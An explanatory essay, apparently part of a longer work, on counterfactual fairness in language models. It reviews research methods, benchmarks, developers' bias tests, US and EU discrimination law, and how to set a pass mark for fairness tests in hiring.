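Okanović and colleagues use survey data to remove disparities. In their main example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age and asks a language model for a story that includes their education, employment and salary. Sex may affect employment and salary through education, but not directly.

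1. A language model identifies which facts the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. Software fits a statistical model of these facts to census data.
3. A causal diagram comes from a library, or a language model proposes one.
4. The analyst chooses which effects to remove and which paths to keep, and the software adjusts the data accordingly.
5. The software draws a record from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around it.

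The fourth step uses the method from *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, which keeps people's ranks. For example, a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile among women of her age, education and employment gets the salary at the 70th percentile among men of the same age and education, with her employment status adjusted in the same way. Her education stays the same, so her new salary still reflects any effect of sex on education. As Silva's example showed, no data can confirm the assumption that she would have the same rank if she were a man.

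If the analyst instead removes every effect of sex, the adjusted data give men and women of the same age the same distribution of education, employment and salary. The analyst can also use the method in reverse, to predict a person's sex. For a 40-year-old graduate who earns $52,000, the prediction is based only on the proportions of men and women among 40-year-olds, not on the degree or salary.

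Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on three surveys and a synthetic population. When they removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects together, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining disparity included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they permitted effects through education in the synthetic population, a larger salary gap remained, as intended.

The 20 results are less impressive than they sound because the language models no longer make decisions about the applicant. They turn records from the same adjusted data into stories, so the comparisons mostly check that the stories preserve the facts in those records. Okanović and colleagues also generated the stories only once, so the intervals do not reflect variation between runs.

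A causal model is harder to apply to real applicants than to invented ones. If a woman supplies her actual education and employment, these may already include effects of sex that the analyst wants to remove. Adding a fair salary would then mix actual facts with counterfactual ones in the same record. Okanović and colleagues suggest overwriting the facts she supplied, which makes sense for a fictional profile but would be strange in a job application.

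### Correcting a model with guessed counterfactuals

Anderson and colleagues tested activation corrections on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, so their results are not evidence about correcting a language model. For some corrections, they used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict what else would change with a person's race, and for others they changed only race.

They learned each correction on one dataset and tested it on both. The table shows how each correction, at the strength they selected, changed the average effect of race on predicted probabilities.

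| Correction learned from | Tested on infection data | Tested on COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Infection data, race flipped | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| COMPAS data, race flipped | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| Infection data, Llama's rewrites | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| COMPAS data, Llama's rewrites | −0.088 | −0.046 |

Corrections from flipping race reduced the effect by 0.089 to 0.154 in three cases. The fourth, learned and tested on the COMPAS data, helped slightly at lower strengths but made the effect larger at this strength. Anderson and colleagues suspect that it failed because flipping race did not change other features that are highly correlated with race. Corrections from Llama's rewrites reduced the effect by 0.018 to 0.088 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

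They also conclude that the corrections worked mainly on the direct effect of race, not on effects through correlated features. That does not follow from their calculation, because it classifies effects as direct or indirect by whether they pass through the chosen layer of the network. An effect of race through prior convictions could count as either.

Anderson and colleagues discarded 32% of Llama's rewrites for the infection data and 23% for COMPAS as implausible because they conflicted with causal arrows that an algorithm had learned from the data. That algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, so the check may be wrong if either assumption fails.

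### Reusing the same randomness

The stricter version of counterfactual fairness requires a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal. A language model that samples its answers normally fails this requirement because each run uses fresh randomness. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) treat that randomness as a background variable and keep it fixed when the text changes.

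The software samples text using the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next piece of text, it draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the piece's probability, then picks the piece with the highest total. This selects each piece with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The software saves the state of its random number generator so that it can reuse the same random numbers after the change.

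Suppose a model must answer yes or no in one word, and it says yes with probability p under one name and q under the other. If both runs use the same random numbers, the answers differ with probability |p − q|. In the earlier example, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, sharing the random numbers lowers the expected flip rate from 50% to 10%. If the rest of the computation is exactly repeatable, identical prompts always get the same answer, so a single flip proves that the name changed the probabilities. For these one-word answers, the stricter requirement holds exactly when p = q, the same condition the original definition sets for such a pair.

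This result depends on the sampler. Suppose p = q = 0.5, and the software outputs yes when a random number is below 0.5 under one name but above 0.5 under the other. The probabilities are right, but changing the name flips every answer. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the general point that the same probabilities are compatible with different counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel method by its simplicity and its history in research on choice. The problem is milder for language models than for people, because a tester can choose the sampler but can't choose how race affects an applicant's life.

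Longer outputs are more complicated. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a fictional captain's name from Lyra to Maeve, the story began the same way, but Lyra ended up alone while Maeve found her lost love. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method also favours the original wording, because it always raises the counterfactual probability of the piece of text first observed.

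Chatzi and colleagues also had two small models generate fictional census records, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the text that followed using the same random draws. To measure the direct effect on income, they kept every other fact written before income the same. To measure the total effect, they allowed everything written after the person's sex to change. In Llama 3 8B's records, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men. Yet the generated men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing medians would not have shown the effect.

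The causal order in this test is just the order of the text. Each record listed sex, then race, then income, then education. Changing a person's sex could therefore change their race, but could not affect their income through education. These counterfactuals describe how the model writes records, and Chatzi and colleagues accept that they may not match people's understanding of cause and effect.

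If the random numbers used to generate a text weren't saved, Ravfogel and colleagues sample them from the values that could have produced it. They then change the model instead of the prompt and generate text again with the same numbers. Even narrow changes had side effects. Steering a model's representation of gender altered unrelated text, so correcting bias by adjusting activations may change more than intended.

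### Where the causal knowledge comes from

Replaying a language model's randomness holds the model's background variables fixed, but not the applicant's. A tester who changes the sex on a law school application must still decide which grades and scores would have been different.

Plečko, and Okanović and colleagues, answer such questions with a causal diagram and survey data. Surveys can give the sizes of effects once the diagram is settled, but they cannot show that the diagram is right. The people surveyed may also differ from those who apply. Out-of-context prompting and Llama's rewrites need no survey, but they depend on a language model correctly predicting what would have changed.

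In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues tested that ability with 2,377 short scenarios. They asked models to rewrite each one as if some event had been different, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion for that scenario. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since replaced by newer models, averaged 53.94%.

The most common error was to change things that the altered event does not affect. In one scenario, a professor notices that the sky is clear whenever he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini answered that the sky would have been clear. A model that makes the same mistake with race would change an applicant's file to include traits that are more common in the other group, whether or not race causes them.

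## Can counterfactual fairness serve as a standard for language models?

A standard has to specify what counts as passing. OpenAI has published results from a test that changes a user's name, and the American standards agency NIST suggests similar prompts, but neither sets a pass mark or requires a causal model.

### Tests without pass marks

OpenAI included its test in the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied the model's release. In each test conversation, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. OpenAI uses GPT-4o, an older model, to rate whether the responses to male and female names differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. The test does not cover race, although OpenAI's earlier study of names in ChatGPT compared four racial and ethnic groups.

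The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in everyday use. This estimate may be wrong for GPT-5.6, because a newer model may give biased responses to different prompts.

OpenAI shows the result in a chart but doesn't say what score would count as failing. The biology tests in the same card do have thresholds. On virology troubleshooting, for example, OpenAI compares the model's score with 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieved. It uses such comparisons to decide which safeguards the model needs.

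OpenAI also included a first-person fairness test in the GPT-5.5 card. But none of the eleven numbered sections in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is about bias. OpenAI may still run the test without giving it a section.

The bias section of one Anthropic system card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. A second Anthropic card has the same three headings. The political test uses pairs of prompts that differ in the opinion requested, not in anyone's demographic group. eWeek, a technology news site, gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens it.

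Scores on the political test ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2025). A pass mark for such a test would depend on who grades it. Claude graded the responses, and when Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of them too, the two disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed even though one of them, while polite, did not do what the user had asked.

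NIST mentions counterfactual prompts twice in AI 600-1, its 2024 profile for generative AI, once as a way to explain a model's outputs and once as a form of red-teaming (a deliberate search for failures) that can reveal harmful bias. For business processes that produce categories or numbers, it suggests group measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds. It sets no pass mark for any of these.

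NIST also suggests that developers show each metric measures the concept it is meant to measure. A company that reports a paired-prompt test as evidence of counterfactual fairness would then have to explain why nothing else in the prompt depends on the person's group.

Autio, Schwartz and colleagues state in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* that the framework their profile accompanies is voluntary. They wrote the profile under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST still publishes the profile, but the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework.

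### What the law compares

American law has a test that resembles a paired prompt. Under the disparate treatment doctrine, an employer may not treat someone worse because of their race or sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that "because of" calls for a but-for test, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. If a model rejects an application from Lakisha but would have accepted the same application from Emily, the name was a but-for cause of the rejection.

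The Court also stressed that the law protects individuals. An employer who fires a woman for not being feminine enough and a man for not being masculine enough may treat the sexes equally as groups but has discriminated twice. Similarly, a model that changes 40 decisions in one direction and 38 in the other because of names could be discriminating in each of those 78 cases, even though the groups' acceptance rates barely differ.

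The result of a but-for test depends on what stays fixed. *Bostock* concerned employees fired for being gay or transgender. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and concluded that an employer who fires only the man discriminates because of sex. Justice Alito objected in his dissent that these two employees differ in sexual orientation as well as sex.

Suppose a tester takes a prompt about "a gay man" and changes only "man" to "woman". A model that rejects all gay applicants passes this test, even though its decisions would be discriminatory under the majority's reasoning. To make the majority's comparison, the tester must also change "gay" to "straight", because a woman attracted to men is straight. If attraction to men stays fixed, sexual orientation is a causal descendant of sex. The majority's comparison and the original definition of counterfactual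 fairness both let this descendant change, but a simple word swap holds it fixed.

Showing that a model's answer changes with a person's name does not settle a legal case. Disparate treatment generally requires intent, and it is unclear how that requirement applies to an employer who did not know that names affected its model's answers.

The disparate impact doctrine starts with group outcomes instead. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a model accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer may have to justify the model as a business necessity. A model that ignores names can fail this test because the rest of the applications differ between groups.

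Neither doctrine requires counterfactual fairness, and in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex. The fair insurance rule X − 2A and the Level 3 law school model both make this kind of adjustment to achieve counterfactual fairness. An employer who corrected a hiring test in the same way, to remove the effects of earlier discrimination, could be breaking the law.

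American courts have also become less willing to let institutions consider race. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) cite the 2023 Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. They argue that such rulings do not necessarily prohibit algorithms that consider group differences, and that these policies generally do not apply to generative models.

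Federal policy has also turned against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 sought to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. However, Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, so a president cannot repeal it by order, and workers can still sue.

Some states and cities have added rules on AI in employment. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 covers AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Since 2023, New York City has required annual audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, but the city sets no minimum ratio. The federal government has opposed some state rules, and a December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to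 challenge state AI laws in court.

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than one treats, or would treat, another person in a comparable situation, so the comparison can be hypothetical. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

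The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but the act does not prescribe a fairness measure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

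### One model, many uses

People use the same language model to screen applicants, write emails and ask about symptoms, whereas a hiring law covers one kind of decision. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can guarantee any of the usual forms of fairness for a model with so many uses.

They begin with fairness through unawareness. Language models learn from ordinary text, which is full of clues about people's groups, and removing those clues also damages the text. In their example, a text says that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint that she speaks Portuguese and was visiting Brazil.

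This first argument matters less for counterfactual fairness, which allows a predictor to use A. In the Red Car example, the insurer needs to know a driver's race to remove its effect. Anthis and colleagues' argument about different uses is more relevant. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone writing an email about a conflict at work may need the model to take into account any role gender played, and a doctor may need it to consider a patient's sex or pregnancy. Removing information about gender for the lender could make the model worse for the email writer and the doctor.

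They add that the causal structure behind even a single task is often difficult to identify. A general-purpose model would need the right structure for every population and every use. The number of cases also grows with the number of protected attributes, especially if combinations such as race and sex matter.

In the two-worlds example, a predictor that must be fair in both worlds has to give everyone the same prediction. But this assumes that the predictor has the same inputs in both worlds and cannot tell which one it is in. A language model can identify from the prompt whether it is assessing a loan or a symptom, so it could follow a different rule for each task. If somebody knew the right causal model for every task, being fair at all of them would involve no contradiction. But nobody has these causal models, and users keep finding tasks that the developer did not foresee.

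Companies also combine models, for example by having one summarise job applications and another rank the summaries. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that two fair models can form an unfair system.

When outputs are random, two models that each satisfy counterfactual fairness can combine into a system that violates it. Suppose one model outputs a fair coin toss C, which is 0 or 1. A second model uses the same toss and outputs C for people with A = 0 and 1 − C for people with A = 1. Each model alone gives everyone an equal chance of 0 or 1, so both satisfy Definition 5. But a system that accepts people when the two outputs differ accepts everyone with A = 1 and nobody with A = 0.

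The stricter version of the definition prevents this. If changing A would not change either output for any person, it would also not change anything the system calculates from those outputs alone. A ranking model that receives the original applications as well as the summaries would still need its own test.

(Anthis and colleagues also discuss fairness to the producers of content, such as websites that lose visitors when a model answers questions with their information. That is a separate issue from how a model treats the people it assesses.)

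These arguments do not justify the word "impossibility". Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new framework might avoid the difficulties. On counterfactual fairness, they argue only that accounting for every context would be "an immense challenge". Their case against certifying a model once for all its uses is convincing, but it does not rule out testing a model in one use.

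They recommend such tests themselves, and they want developers to be more open about how people use their models. They also suggest using AI for evaluations that would take people too long, but warn that the evaluating model may have its own biases. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such systems in general. It proposes specifying the processes that the companies providing and deploying them should follow.

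### When the right answer depends on the group

Even within one task, giving every group the same answer can be wrong. Some word swaps should change a toxicity score, and some changes of group should change legal advice. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear can forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions, to test whether models recognise such differences. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

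Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with questions about facts such as employment law, grounds for asylum, or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues keep the two kinds separate because users may reject the values behind a normative benchmark. They also advise against averaging scores across benchmarks.

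They use two measures. Let h be the number of questions that call for a distinction and that the model answers correctly, out of 1,000. Let w be the number of questions that call for equal treatment but where the model picks one group anyway. Then

DiffAware = h / 1,000 and CtxtAware = h / (h + w).

If h is 600 and w is 200, DiffAware is 0.6 and CtxtAware is 0.75. Random guessing gives about one third on both. A model scores 0 on DiffAware if it always answers that the groups are the same.

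Between September and December 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had done best on two existing fairness tests, BBQ and the 70 decision scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Among the ten, models with more general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores.

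Wang and colleagues tried four instructions to be unbiased on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some answers changed from right to wrong, as when a model that had answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Prompts to look for differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

The usual tests would not have revealed this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

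*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions whether the models fail to notice the differences. It suggests that a model may fall back on equal treatment because it has to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Across four benchmarks and ten models, asking the model first to identify the relevant differences and then to decide worked significantly better than asking for the answer directly. If this explanation is right, some of the low scores may be due to how the questions were put.

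The benchmarks have other limits. The legal questions reflect American law at the end of 2024 and come from only 66 scenarios, each of which Wang and colleagues reworded about 15 times. Performance on multiple-choice questions may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Most questions are also about groups or general rules, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns predictions about individuals.

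The results are still a problem for any rule that a change of group must never change the output. The original definition and the word swap both face this problem. If A is the applicant's religion and the output is whether the shop must allow a head covering, the correct answer depends on A. Somebody has to decide whether religion is a legitimate reason for a different answer before applying either test.

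### A standard for one use

These objections are easier to meet for a single use, such as deciding which applicants for a sales job get an interview. A standard for that use would have to state:

- which protected attributes it covers, and which names or other markers represent them;
- which information may affect the decision even if group membership has influenced it, such as exam scores;
- the full prompt and settings that the employer will use, since adding a company's details has produced large gaps that short prompts missed;
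- the largest effect that counts as a pass, and how precisely the test must measure it.

A stricter pass mark requires a larger test. Each pair of applications scores +1 if only the first name gets a yes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. If 7.8% of decisions change with the name, as in the earlier example, and the average score is close to zero, the variance is about 0.078. The average over n independent pairs then has a standard error of √(0.078/n). Measuring the gap between the groups to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 pairs. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 12,000, half the number that Gao and colleagues used for each model in their hiring study.

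A standard that also protects individuals might require that a name typically change an applicant's chances by no more than five percentage points. An effect of that size adds only 0.05², or 0.25 percentage points, to the expected flip rate. If repeated runs of the same prompt disagree 6% of the time, measuring this increase to within 0.25 points takes about 70,000 pairs with different names and as many with the same name. An employer whose system always gives the same answer to the same prompt needs far fewer, because every flip then comes from the changed prompt.

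It makes more sense to base a model's pass mark on the smallest effect that a test of reasonable size can detect than on human behaviour, and to lower the mark as testing gets cheaper. OpenAI bases some of its biology thresholds on the scores of human experts, and an employer could similarly compare a model with human recruiters. But recruiters favoured white names slightly in the field experiment on large American companies, and it would be strange to approve a model because it discriminates no more than people do. The law on disparate treatment also does not allow a small amount of intentional discrimination.

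The employer is in the best position to run the test, because the developer does not know the final prompt or who will apply. But the employer may not control the model. If the developer replaces the model or the employer rewrites the prompt, the employer has to test again.
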